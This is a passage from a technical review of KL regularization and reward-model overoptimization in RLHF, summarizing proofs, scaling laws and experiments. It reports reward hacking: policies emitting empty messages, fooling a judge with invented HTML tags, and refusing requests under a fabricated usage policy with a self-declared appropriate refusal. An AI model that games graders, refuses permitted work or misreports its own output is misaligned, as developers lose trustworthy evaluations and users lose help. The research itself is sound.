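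No real language model is an ideal Bayesian, so the researchers looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open model. They trained a policy to play a teacher talking with a student, and used the Mixtral base model as both the student and the reference policy. A sentiment classifier rated how positive the student's replies were, and that rating was the reward. A constant per-token KL penalty was hard to tune because it was either too weak to matter once the policy found a good strategy or so strong that the policy never learned. The researchers instead built a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget over each 256-token episode.

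With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to produce empty messages. The student then replied with empty messages too, which the classifier gave a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher's first few empty messages used up much of the budget, but after those, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no KL. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher did this only part of the time.

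GPT-3.5 compared transcripts and rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's in 89% of pairs and better than the 10-nat policy's in 85%. With 10 nats of KL, a policy can routinely do something that only one in 22,000 teachers does. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even that many real teachers repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the policy was probably further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

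When episodes were longer but the total budget was unchanged, the teacher stayed silent roughly as often under the 10-nat budget and more often under the 20-nat budget. A low KL per token therefore gives little assurance for long outputs, and developers should look at the total KL.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that the policy could make silence, a simple behavior, much more likely with little KL divergence, but not that high-reward behavior is simple in general. The argument also doesn't justify dropping the penalty, since a policy with no KL limit could adopt the same behavior without any penalty. Cohen and colleagues prefer KL to total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences in probability. Under a total variation limit, the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize the flawed reward, even if the reference imitates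 people perfectly. They also value KL because it rules out anything the reference would never do, but a language model gives nearly every string some probability, so this excludes very little.

They propose a more cautious reference policy. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the people assigns to it, and it asks for human help with whatever probability remains. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, any policy within a given KL limit of this reference is also within that limit of the people's own policy. Nobody yet knows how to build such a reference for a large language model.

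### Which divergence limits the loss

If KL cannot bound the damage from a wrong reward, another measure of drift might. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, assume only that the proxy reward has a correlation r > 0 with the true reward on the reference policy's own behavior. Their bound uses the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

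χ² = E_π[ π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) − 1 ]

They prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r)·( proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²) )

The gains in proxy and true reward are both measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The proof splits the standardized proxy reward into r times the standardized true reward and a remainder. Under the reference policy, the remainder has a mean of zero and a variance of 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how far a change of policy can raise the remainder's mean, and any proxy gain beyond that limit must come from a higher true reward.

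The one-in-a-million example shows how χ² differs from KL. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1, the glitch is independent of it, and the proxy reward is otherwise accurate. The new policy is only 0.006 nats from the reference, but its χ² is 0.998. The proxy gain of 9.99 is 0.994 standard deviations of the proxy reward, and the term subtracted from it is also 0.994. The guaranteed true gain is therefore zero, which matches the actual true gain.

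The guarantee weakens quickly as the policy moves away from the reference policy, because χ² is always at least e^KL − 1. At 1 nat and a correlation of 0.9, the proxy reward must rise by at least 0.57 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement. At 10 nats, it must rise by at least 65. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some problems the bound can never exceed zero, even though a better policy exists. They count a policy as reward hacking only if its true reward is below the reference policy's, so a policy that avoids reward hacking could still be worse than one trained with a well-tuned penalty.

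In their RLHF experiment, a large reward model served as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The reference policy's true reward was 16.37. Training without regularization reduced it to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. These are medians over five seeds. The two penalties differed by less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, but either was far better than none. The researchers report each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward, which developers usually cannot observe so directly. Researchers have also applied chi-squared regularization to direct training on preference data.

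For agents, it also matters whether the developer measures drift in the policy's actions or in the situations it reaches. The usual penalty compares action probabilities, but small changes in actions can lead to very different situations. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step let glucose move far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, can guarantee improvement in every environment. They recommend comparing how often each policy reaches each situation. For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, the two comparisons give the same KL divergence, but they can differ once tools or other people influence what happens next.

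### Does the penalty leave the real problem alone?

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) objects to relying on a KL limit at all. A limit shrinks the set of policies available to training, but training still selects the one that scores highest on a flawed reward. The paper calls KL regularization a "last-resort hedge" and argues that developers should correct the reward instead.

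The KL penalty doesn't correct the reward. It also holds back good changes along with bad ones, because it depends on how unusual a response is for the reference model, not on whether the reward score is accurate.

But an uncorrected reward can still be useful where its errors are small, and a result in the same paper shows when a KL limit keeps the policy there. For any λ > 0,

E_π[|error|] ≤ (1/λ)·( KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[exp(λ·|error|)] )

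If the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, their mean size under that policy is 0.8. The inequality keeps the mean size below 2.4 for any policy within 2 nats and below 4.7 for any policy within 10 nats, whether or not the errors are independent of quality. If the errors have a heavy tail, the last term is infinite for every λ, so the inequality guarantees nothing, which agrees with Kwa and colleagues' theorems.

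Wang and colleagues use this inequality to justify part of their method, which adjusts the reward to allow for possible errors and assumes larger errors as the policy's KL distance from the reference policy grows. The method has no KL penalty, but it still needs the reference policy to measure that distance.

They also cite two projects that succeeded without a penalty, but both trained models on reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer. In their own experiments with a learned reward, training on the corrected reward reached a higher peak true reward than plain GRPO (1.43 against 1.27). Every run in that comparison had β = 0, so the experiments do not show whether correcting the reward works better than a tuned penalty, or whether using both would work better than either alone.

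## How far can a model drift before true quality falls?

As a policy drifts from the reference, true quality tends to rise at first and fall later. To find the turning point, researchers need a better measure of quality than the proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization policies to different strengths against an early version of their reward model, with one policy ending up 250 nats from where it started. They then asked human labelers to compare the results with the reference summaries in the dataset. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

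A curve like this is expensive to measure because each point requires many human comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters, which gave them enough points to fit formulas.

### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was the 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained. Its score, called the gold reward, is by definition the true reward in this experiment. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to ordinary instructions, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10,000 for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

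They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using reinforcement learning with PPO and, separately, best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They calculated the KL distance of best-of-n with the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000.

One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 responses, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, the top-ranked one described a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, the top-ranked one was about a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's. Gold scores on single prompts fluctuate like this, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

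### Why the curves use the square root of KL

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward rises roughly linearly with √KL during RLHF. This is expected for small updates. If training shifts the policy's probabilities by a small amount δ, the expected reward changes in proportion to δ. KL grows in proportion to δ² because it has its minimum at the reference policy, so the change in reward is proportional to √KL.

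Bai and colleagues guessed that the line might also be an upper limit. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) proved a limit of this form that no algorithm can exceed when the reward's tails under the reference policy are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives an exact formula in place of the limit. The optimal policy's gain equals the penalty weight times the sum of two divergences, KL(π\*‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π\*). In the earlier example with responses A and B and a penalty weight of 1, these are 0.111 and 0.120 nats, and their sum, 0.231, equals the rise in A's probability. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the formula reduces to σ√(2·KL).

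All of this concerns the reward that training optimizes. When that reward is a proxy, the true reward bends away from the line.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues write d for √KL and R for the gain in gold reward over the reference policy. These formulas fit their data:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the measurements. Roughly, α describes how fast quality improves at the start, and β describes how strongly the curve bends down. This β is different from the weight of the KL penalty, which is also written as β.

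Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/2β. For reinforcement learning, α − β·ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The reinforcement learning gain falls back to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is e times the peak's d and about 7.4 times its KL.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain under reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^1.5 ≈ 4.48, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and returns to zero at d = e^2.5 ≈ 12.2, or about 148 nats.

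| KL distance (nats) | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 1.11 |
| 148.4 | 0.00 |
| 200 | −0.84 |

Under this formula, true quality changes slowly near its peak, so a developer can miss the best KL distance by a factor of two and lose little of the gain. A policy at half the best distance keeps 95% of the maximum gain, and one at twice the best distance keeps 92%, whatever the values of α and β.

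But the peak is hard to locate even roughly, because its position depends exponentially on α/β. With α still at 1, the peak is at 7.4 nats when β is 0.5 and at 106 nats when β is 0.3. A KL limit that worked well for one reward model may therefore be far too loose or far too tight for the next.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the new points followed the curve. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker because, although they checked that a fit to small KL distances extends to larger ones, they had already seen the data at larger distances when they chose the formula. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite. They tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which fixes the slope, but the new formula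 extrapolated much worse.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem on light tails implies that independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not be enough to make the true reward fall. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion and attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were better throughout that data, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher and would keep doing so after extra length stopped helping.

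### What moves the peak

With a larger reward model, the model being trained can drift further before the gold score peaks. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for all reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as size increased. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons raised the gold score, while going over the same ones four times did not.

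The size of the policy mattered less than Gao and colleagues had expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

They compared only two sizes, and newer results suggest the opposite. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies on the verdicts of a language model that reasons before choosing between two stories. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold ratings. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while two smaller ones peaked near the end of the roughly 460 recorded steps. Because these are training steps rather than nats,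 the largest policy may have exploited the training judge sooner or simply moved further with each step. Either way, a stopping point chosen on a small model could be much too late for a large one.

How far a model can drift depends heavily on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and it also took more KL to overoptimize. Some of the movement in a reinforcement learning run is unrelated to the reward but still adds to the KL distance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found a similar difference on summarization and safety tasks. Best-of-n came close to the highest possible reward at each KL distance, while their best PPO, GRPO and DPO runs stayed well below it.

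When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward. They conclude that KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization between methods. A 10-nat limit taken from best-of-n experiments is therefore of little use in setting a limit for a PPO run.

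### What the penalty changed

The reinforcement learning results from Gao and colleagues cited so far all come from runs without a KL penalty. They left it out after varying its weight in an experiment where the policy and the proxy each had 1.2 billion parameters. At any KL distance, the gold reward was the same for all weights. A heavier penalty only made the policy stop moving sooner, so its effect on true quality resembled that of early stopping (ending the run at an earlier checkpoint).

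At the same KL distance, penalized runs scored higher on the proxy but no higher on the gold model, so all of the extra reward was error. Because the penalty widened the gap between proxy and true reward, Gao and colleagues set it to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

This is some of the best evidence that removing the penalty from a run with a learned reward can be harmless. An unpenalized run passes through every level of true reward that the penalized runs reached, so a developer who stops it at the peak loses no true reward compared with them. But Gao and colleagues needed the gold model to see the peak, and a developer who has only the proxy would see its score keep rising past that point. The experiment also measured only gold reward, not forgetting or lost diversity.

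The paper adds that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training algorithm. According to replies under leogao's forum post on the paper, *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, the effect did not appear in some other settings but did appear in other environments, and the team was less confident in it than in the rest of the paper.

A reader there pointed out that penalized and unpenalized policies at the same KL distance differ in proxy reward, so they must behave differently even though the gold model happens to score them alike. The reader argued that the match with early stopping should therefore break down as reward models improve. If the proxy were nearly perfect, a higher proxy reward at the same KL distance would also mean a higher true reward, and the penalty would help. The reply, which was only a guess, was that penalized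 runs take many more steps to cover the same distance and that something goes wrong in the extra steps, though this might disappear with good enough reward models.

The runs without a penalty still had PPO's trust region, and Gao and colleagues note that it makes the distance from the original policy grow much more slowly. They don't know why this indirect restraint seems to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

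In an earlier study using the same kind of instructions, Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate models trained with different penalty weights. Weights of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and the best weights were around 0.01 to 0.02. This does not contradict the finding of Gao and colleagues, who compared policies at equal KL distances. Without a penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run of fixed length can end far beyond the peak in true quality. If the peak comes at step 1,000, the reinforcement learning formula predicts that the gain will be gone by about step 2,700. A developer who sets the weight to zero and changes nothing else should expect similarly poor results.

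Even a well-chosen KL limit is only a rough guide to where true quality starts to fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compares the KL penalty with a method that directly estimates which responses the reward model's training data cover. With the penalty, gold reward rose consistently only close to the initial policy, while the other method avoided overoptimization at larger KL distances. The paper's explanation is that the responses within a certain KL distance are not the same set as the responses the reward model can score reliably, so a KL limit is safe only while the reward model can reliably score every response within it.

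### How much drift the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons help, but they could not find a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, they find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their theory starts from a large pool of possible responses, each with an independent, normally distributed true reward of standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability p. If p is large, prompts share many suitable answers, so a comparison made for one prompt is often useful for another. The reference policy picks among suitable responses without knowing their rewards. The theorem then covers every policy within K nats of the reference, however it uses the M comparisons:

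gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)} )

The two terms inside the minimum come from separate arguments. The first comes from the familiar argument about drift, in which a standard inequality bounds the gain by K/t + tσ²/2 for any t > 0. Minimizing this bound over t gives σ√(2K).

The second argument is that the comparison data limit the possible gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. They provide no information about any other response, so choosing a response outside this set gains nothing on average. For a given prompt, only about 2pM of the compared responses are suitable. Even a policy that always found the best of them could gain no more than σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)), because the maximum of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

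Drift beyond ln(1 + 2pM) nats therefore cannot raise the ceiling on the gain. If p = 0.001 and M = 300,000, the useful KL budget is ln 601, or about 6.4 nats, and the gain cannot exceed 3.6σ. Doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful budget and raises the ceiling by 5%. Doubling the useful budget would take about 600 times as much data. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with log(pM), since a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

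They also prove that, if the comparisons are chosen well, a policy can come within a constant factor of a similar bound, with ln(p√(2M)) in place of ln(1 + 2pM). This guarantee requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, but in the example it is 0.77. Reaching 4 would take 8 million comparisons, so only the ceiling applies to the example's dataset. Nobody has measured p for a real dataset, and each tenfold increase in p adds about 2.3 nats to the budget, so 6.4 is an illustration and not a setting to copy.

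The theorem explains why further drift stops improving true quality, but not why quality then falls. In the proof of the second result, the proxy is the average true reward given the data, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score. When a model is optimized against such a proxy, loosening the KL limit can never reduce the expected true reward. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model that gives high scores to some responses without evidence about their quality.

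To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a fixed reference policy and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 pairwise comparisons of these responses. For 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, they recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n. They then repeated the test, this time reweighting the same responses by exp(proxy reward/penalty weight), which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

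With noise-free labels, a straight line in √log M explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. When label noise flipped a third of the comparisons, the line in √log M explained 94.7% to 96.3%. The slow growth is well supported, but the square root is less certain because a line in log M fit the smallest proxy almost as well with noise-free labels and slightly better with noisy ones. Statistical tests favored the square root only for the two larger proxies with noise-free labels.

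The experiment varied the amount of data and used the gold model to find the best n afterwards. It did not test whether log(pM) picks the right KL budget in advance. It also did not train any policies, which matters because PPO uses many nats on changes that don't raise the reward. If an ideal policy could use up the information in a dataset within 6.4 nats, a PPO run on the same data might still be improving at 20 nats. The same ceiling on the gain applies to both, but they may approach it at different KL distances.

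### Fresh comparisons along the way

Instead of stretching one dataset further, a developer can collect new comparisons on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for this. Suppose k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the constants stay the same, and the distances add up. Each round gains (d/k)·(α − β·ln(d/k)), so the total is

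R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d + β·ln k)

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, four rounds that end about 20 nats from the start would gain 4.3 instead of 1.8.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a policy of 410 million parameters, proxy reward models of 70 and 160 million, and a gold reward model of 7 billion. They used a very weak KL penalty throughout, with a weight of 0.0001. In the first round, the average gold score turned negative beyond about 200 nats. When they restarted the policy from the supervised model in each round, the fourth-round policies kept positive scores even at large distances. Retraining the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The improvement flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained.

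Those policies returned to the start each time, so their distances did not add up as the formula assumes. The variant that continued from the latest policy came closest to the assumption but did worst. It overoptimized in the first two rounds, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth, even with new comparisons. But each round ran for a full 6,000 steps, while the formula assumes short rounds that end before much damage is done. Wolf and colleagues conclude that stopping early matters most for developers who build each round on the last, because a policy that has gone well past its peak is hard to recover.

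## What happens without the penalty when the reward is a learned model or a judge?

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, a policy trained without the KL penalty reached the same true reward as a penalized one, so removing the penalty caused no loss if training stopped in time. Other researchers have since dropped the penalty with different reward models, language models as judges, and rubrics. Some of them also found no loss, but the most direct comparison found a clear one.

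### An early trial with low-rank adapters

Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, trained LLaMA 7B with PPO against a reward model built from human preferences, with and without the KL penalty. They had two GPUs instead of the eight needed to train the full model, so they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weight matrices and learns a small correction to some of them. They trained about 0.2% as many parameters as the model contains.

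Language models, used in place of human raters, compared each policy's responses with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. After 100 steps, the policy trained without a penalty won 48.2% of the comparisons. With a KL penalty of β = 0.02, the policy won 46.7%, or 47.5% when negative KL estimates were replaced with zero. The supervised model that these policies started from had won 37.0%. Penalizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure based on KL, gave the best result, 49.8%.

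By step 180, the unpenalized policy's KL distance was about six times that of the policy with the plain penalty, but its win rate was still 47% to 49%. Across all the runs, win rates were highest at a KL distance of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token (10 to 24 nats for a 200-token response) and fell at larger distances. Sun and colleagues also had the models write biographies of 183 people and measured the share of correct claims, which was 39.7% for the supervised model, 39.4% with the penalty and 38.4% without it. The unpenalized policy wrote the longest biographies.

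They suspected that LoRA was keeping the model close to the reference model, as the penalty would have, because most of the weights were frozen. They lacked the hardware to test this by training all the weights without a penalty.

### Four ways of training on AlpacaFarm

Three years later, Ackermann and colleagues trained smaller models without LoRA in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and the same AlpacaFarm instructions. Each supervised model wrote pairs of responses, and GPT-4.1 nano picked the better one. They then trained a reward model, initialized from the same supervised model, on 43,000 to 86,000 of these choices. GPT-4.1 nano also judged the finished policies against reference responses, so its preferences served as the true reward.

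The experiment compared runs with no regularization, the usual KL penalty, the KL penalty combined with reference resets, and gradient regularization (explained below) in place of the penalty. The researchers tuned the strength of each regularizer at each model size. The table gives win rates against the reference responses.

| | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
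| No regularization | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularization | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Without regularization, the smallest model gained nothing from reinforcement learning. The largest gained 18 points, but with a KL penalty it gained more than 26.

The researchers stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, so the gap didn't come from training long past the peak. The best unpenalized checkpoint still lost to the best penalized one by 4 to 9 points at every size. If the penalty only acted like early stopping, the two should have roughly tied.

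### Why stopping early did not close the gap

One likely reason is that these runs had no working trust region. PPO's clipping takes effect only once the policy has moved away from the version that generated the samples. Ackermann and colleagues made a single update per batch, so the two versions were always identical and clipping never took effect. Only the learning rate and a cap on gradient size limited each step. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs had PPO's clipping, and Sun and colleagues' had both clipping and frozen weights. Setting β = 0 therefore removed nearly the only restraint in the newer experiment, while the older ones still had others. A policy that takes large, noisy steps may miss the good region that a slower one would find.

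The penalties differed too, since Ackermann and colleagues put theirs in the loss, while PPO usually includes it in the reward. Gao and colleagues had also warned that their result might depend heavily on hyperparameters.

Luck may have contributed to the penalized runs' advantage, because the researchers tried up to five values of β per model size and reported the best, while the unpenalized runs had no β to tune. At 3B, however, they tried only two values. Picking the better of two equally good but noisy runs gives an average advantage of 0.56 standard deviations over a single run, so luck alone would typically produce the 8.6-point gap only if results varied with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

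They measured some of this variation at 1.5B by repeating the whole pipeline three times, including supervised fine-tuning and reward modeling. The KL penalty gave win rates of 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5%, a standard deviation of about 7 points. Gradient regularization gave 28.3%, 29.2% and 40.2%, beating the penalty each time. Reference resets gave 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4%, the best of the three methods in one repetition and the worst in the other two. The ranking of the regularizers is therefore uncertain, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole loss from using none of them.

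An unpenalized run with early stopping can still be worse than a penalized one, depending on what else restrains the updates.

### Training towards flat optima

Gradient regularization doesn't measure distance from a reference policy at all. It changes the objective to

J(φ) − γ·‖∇J(φ)‖²

where φ stands for the model's weights, J(φ) is the expected proxy reward and γ sets the strength. The second term penalizes a steep gradient. Around a sharp peak, a small change in the weights changes the reward a lot, so the gradient is large. On a broad, flat hilltop it is small. Training therefore favors flat optima, even if a nearby sharp one is slightly higher.

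Ackermann and colleagues argue that the proxy is more accurate at flat optima. Suppose two responses are nearly the same. Their true quality should then be nearly the same as well, so if the proxy scores them very differently, it must be wrong about at least one of them. A policy on a sharp peak of the proxy reward produces many such pairs. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error:

excess loss ≥ 2·(σ(K) − σ(D))²·P

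Here D is the most that the true rewards of two similar responses can differ, K is a threshold larger than D, and P is the share of response pairs that are similar but whose proxy rewards differ by more than K. The excess loss measures how much worse the proxy predicts preferences than the true reward would. For example, if D = 0.2, K = 3 and P = 10%, the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss is at least 0.03 higher than the true reward's. For comparison, random guessing gives a total loss of 0.69.

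The other half of the argument, that flatness in the weights implies flatness in the responses, assumes that the policy draws continuous actions from a normal distribution. A language model picks discrete tokens, and there is no agreed measure of distance between two texts. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so similar responses need not have similar true rewards. The theory also covers only errors at sharp peaks. If the proxy is wrong across a broad, flat region, gradient regularization could steer the policy into it.

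Part of the experimental support comes from summarization, with a larger reward model as the true reward. In runs with reference resets, the gradient norm jumped after each reset, and as it fell again, the proxy became more accurate on the policy's own responses. Compared with a tuned fixed penalty, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, from 68.5% to 76.4% for Pythia 2.8B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The win rate for Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed at about 82%.

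Computing the exact gradient of the new term would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates it. It computes the ordinary gradient g of the loss, moves the weights a small distance ε along it, computes the gradient g′ there, and updates with g + γ·(g′ − g)/ε. Each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, a small increase next to the 7.4 seconds spent writing the responses. The method doesn't need a reference model in memory.

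Gradient regularization depends on details that the theory doesn't explain. In principle, computing g′ requires fresh responses from the shifted model, but reusing the old ones worked better in tests on summarization with Pythia 1B. The best win rate in those tests was 58.4%, lower than the 62.2% that a tuned KL penalty reached on the same task in the main comparison. These results come from single runs and may not be strictly comparable, but they give reason to doubt that gradient regularization always beats the penalty.

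### The same problems with two graders

Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with two kinds of reward. In one, a program compared the policy's answer with the correct answer. In the other, a judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, saw the problem, the correct answer and the policy's full response, and scored correctness from 1 to 5. Both rewards also included points for following the required format. The table shows true accuracy on test problems after training.

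| | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When the rule supplied the reward, removing the penalty did not harm the 1.5B model and raised the 0.5B model's accuracy by about 8 points. When the judge supplied the reward, the 1.5B model trained without the penalty lost almost all its ability to solve the problems, even though the judge was given the correct answer. Keeping the penalty prevented this collapse, but the model still scored 17 points lower than the one trained with the rule and the same penalty.

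At 0.5B, the researchers could see that the policy fooled the judge by filling its responses with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. This may have worked because the judge's prompt used similar tags to separate the problem, the response and the correct solution. The judge's scores rose sharply, while true accuracy peaked early and then fell. Unlike the AlpacaFarm results, this result fits Gao and colleagues' account, since stopping near the early peak would have avoided much of the decline. But here too, the peak was visible only in the true accuracy.

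A better judge also helped. Training with a 4-billion-parameter judge and no regularization gave about the same accuracy as training with the 1.5-billion-parameter judge and gradient regularization, and the two runs took about equally long.

The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds. The penalty's small advantage with the judge, 24.2% against 20.7%, is within the noise, but the drop it causes with the rule is larger than the noise. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs, so a weaker penalty might have done less harm. With their β of 0.05 and two points for a correct answer, the formula for the optimal policy predicts almost perfect accuracy even on a problem that the starting model solves once in a million tries. The penalty therefore probably slowed learning, and a longer run might have made up some of the drop.

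*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes another way the penalty can reduce accuracy when a checker accepts some wrong answers. The penalty keeps the policy close to the base model's mix of accepted answers, which helps only if that mix is better than the one training would reach without the penalty. In one experiment, raising β to 0.3 lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821 and cancelled a side effect of training that had been making exploits rarer.

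Even when a rule computes the reward, an unregularized run can improve unevenly. On MATH, a harder set of problems, Ackermann and colleagues' unregularized model kept improving after step 250 on the categories that were easiest for it. On the hardest categories, its accuracy fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while accuracy with gradient regularization rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues did not train with a KL penalty on this task.

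A rising gradient norm may be a warning sign, but a small one doesn't prove that a run is going well. In the runs with a judge, the norm rose as the policy began to exploit the judge. But in *SAGE* (2026), a paper on exploration in reasoning training, the GRPO runs without KL had smaller gradient norms throughout and earned higher training rewards, yet did substantially worse in the final evaluation.

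### Larger models, judges and rubrics

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters with β = 0 for up to 1,200 steps. They left the penalty out because it had not improved performance. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores. Some of these gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first.

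Policies trained on judges that didn't reason overoptimized, even when the judge had 14 billion parameters. Policies trained on reasoning judges scored very highly with the gold judge too. But when the researchers read the responses, they found that the policy refused the request, made up a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and added an assessment declaring the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for a public benchmark, where an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Early stopping based on the gold judge would not have caught this, because the gold judge's score was still high.

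These results show that removing the penalty can go badly wrong with a judge, but they don't show that keeping it would have helped. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) kept a small penalty (β = 0.01), and the policy still exploited the grader. Each prompt had a rubric, or list of criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria a language model judged the response to meet. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions and had three stronger models recheck the grades.

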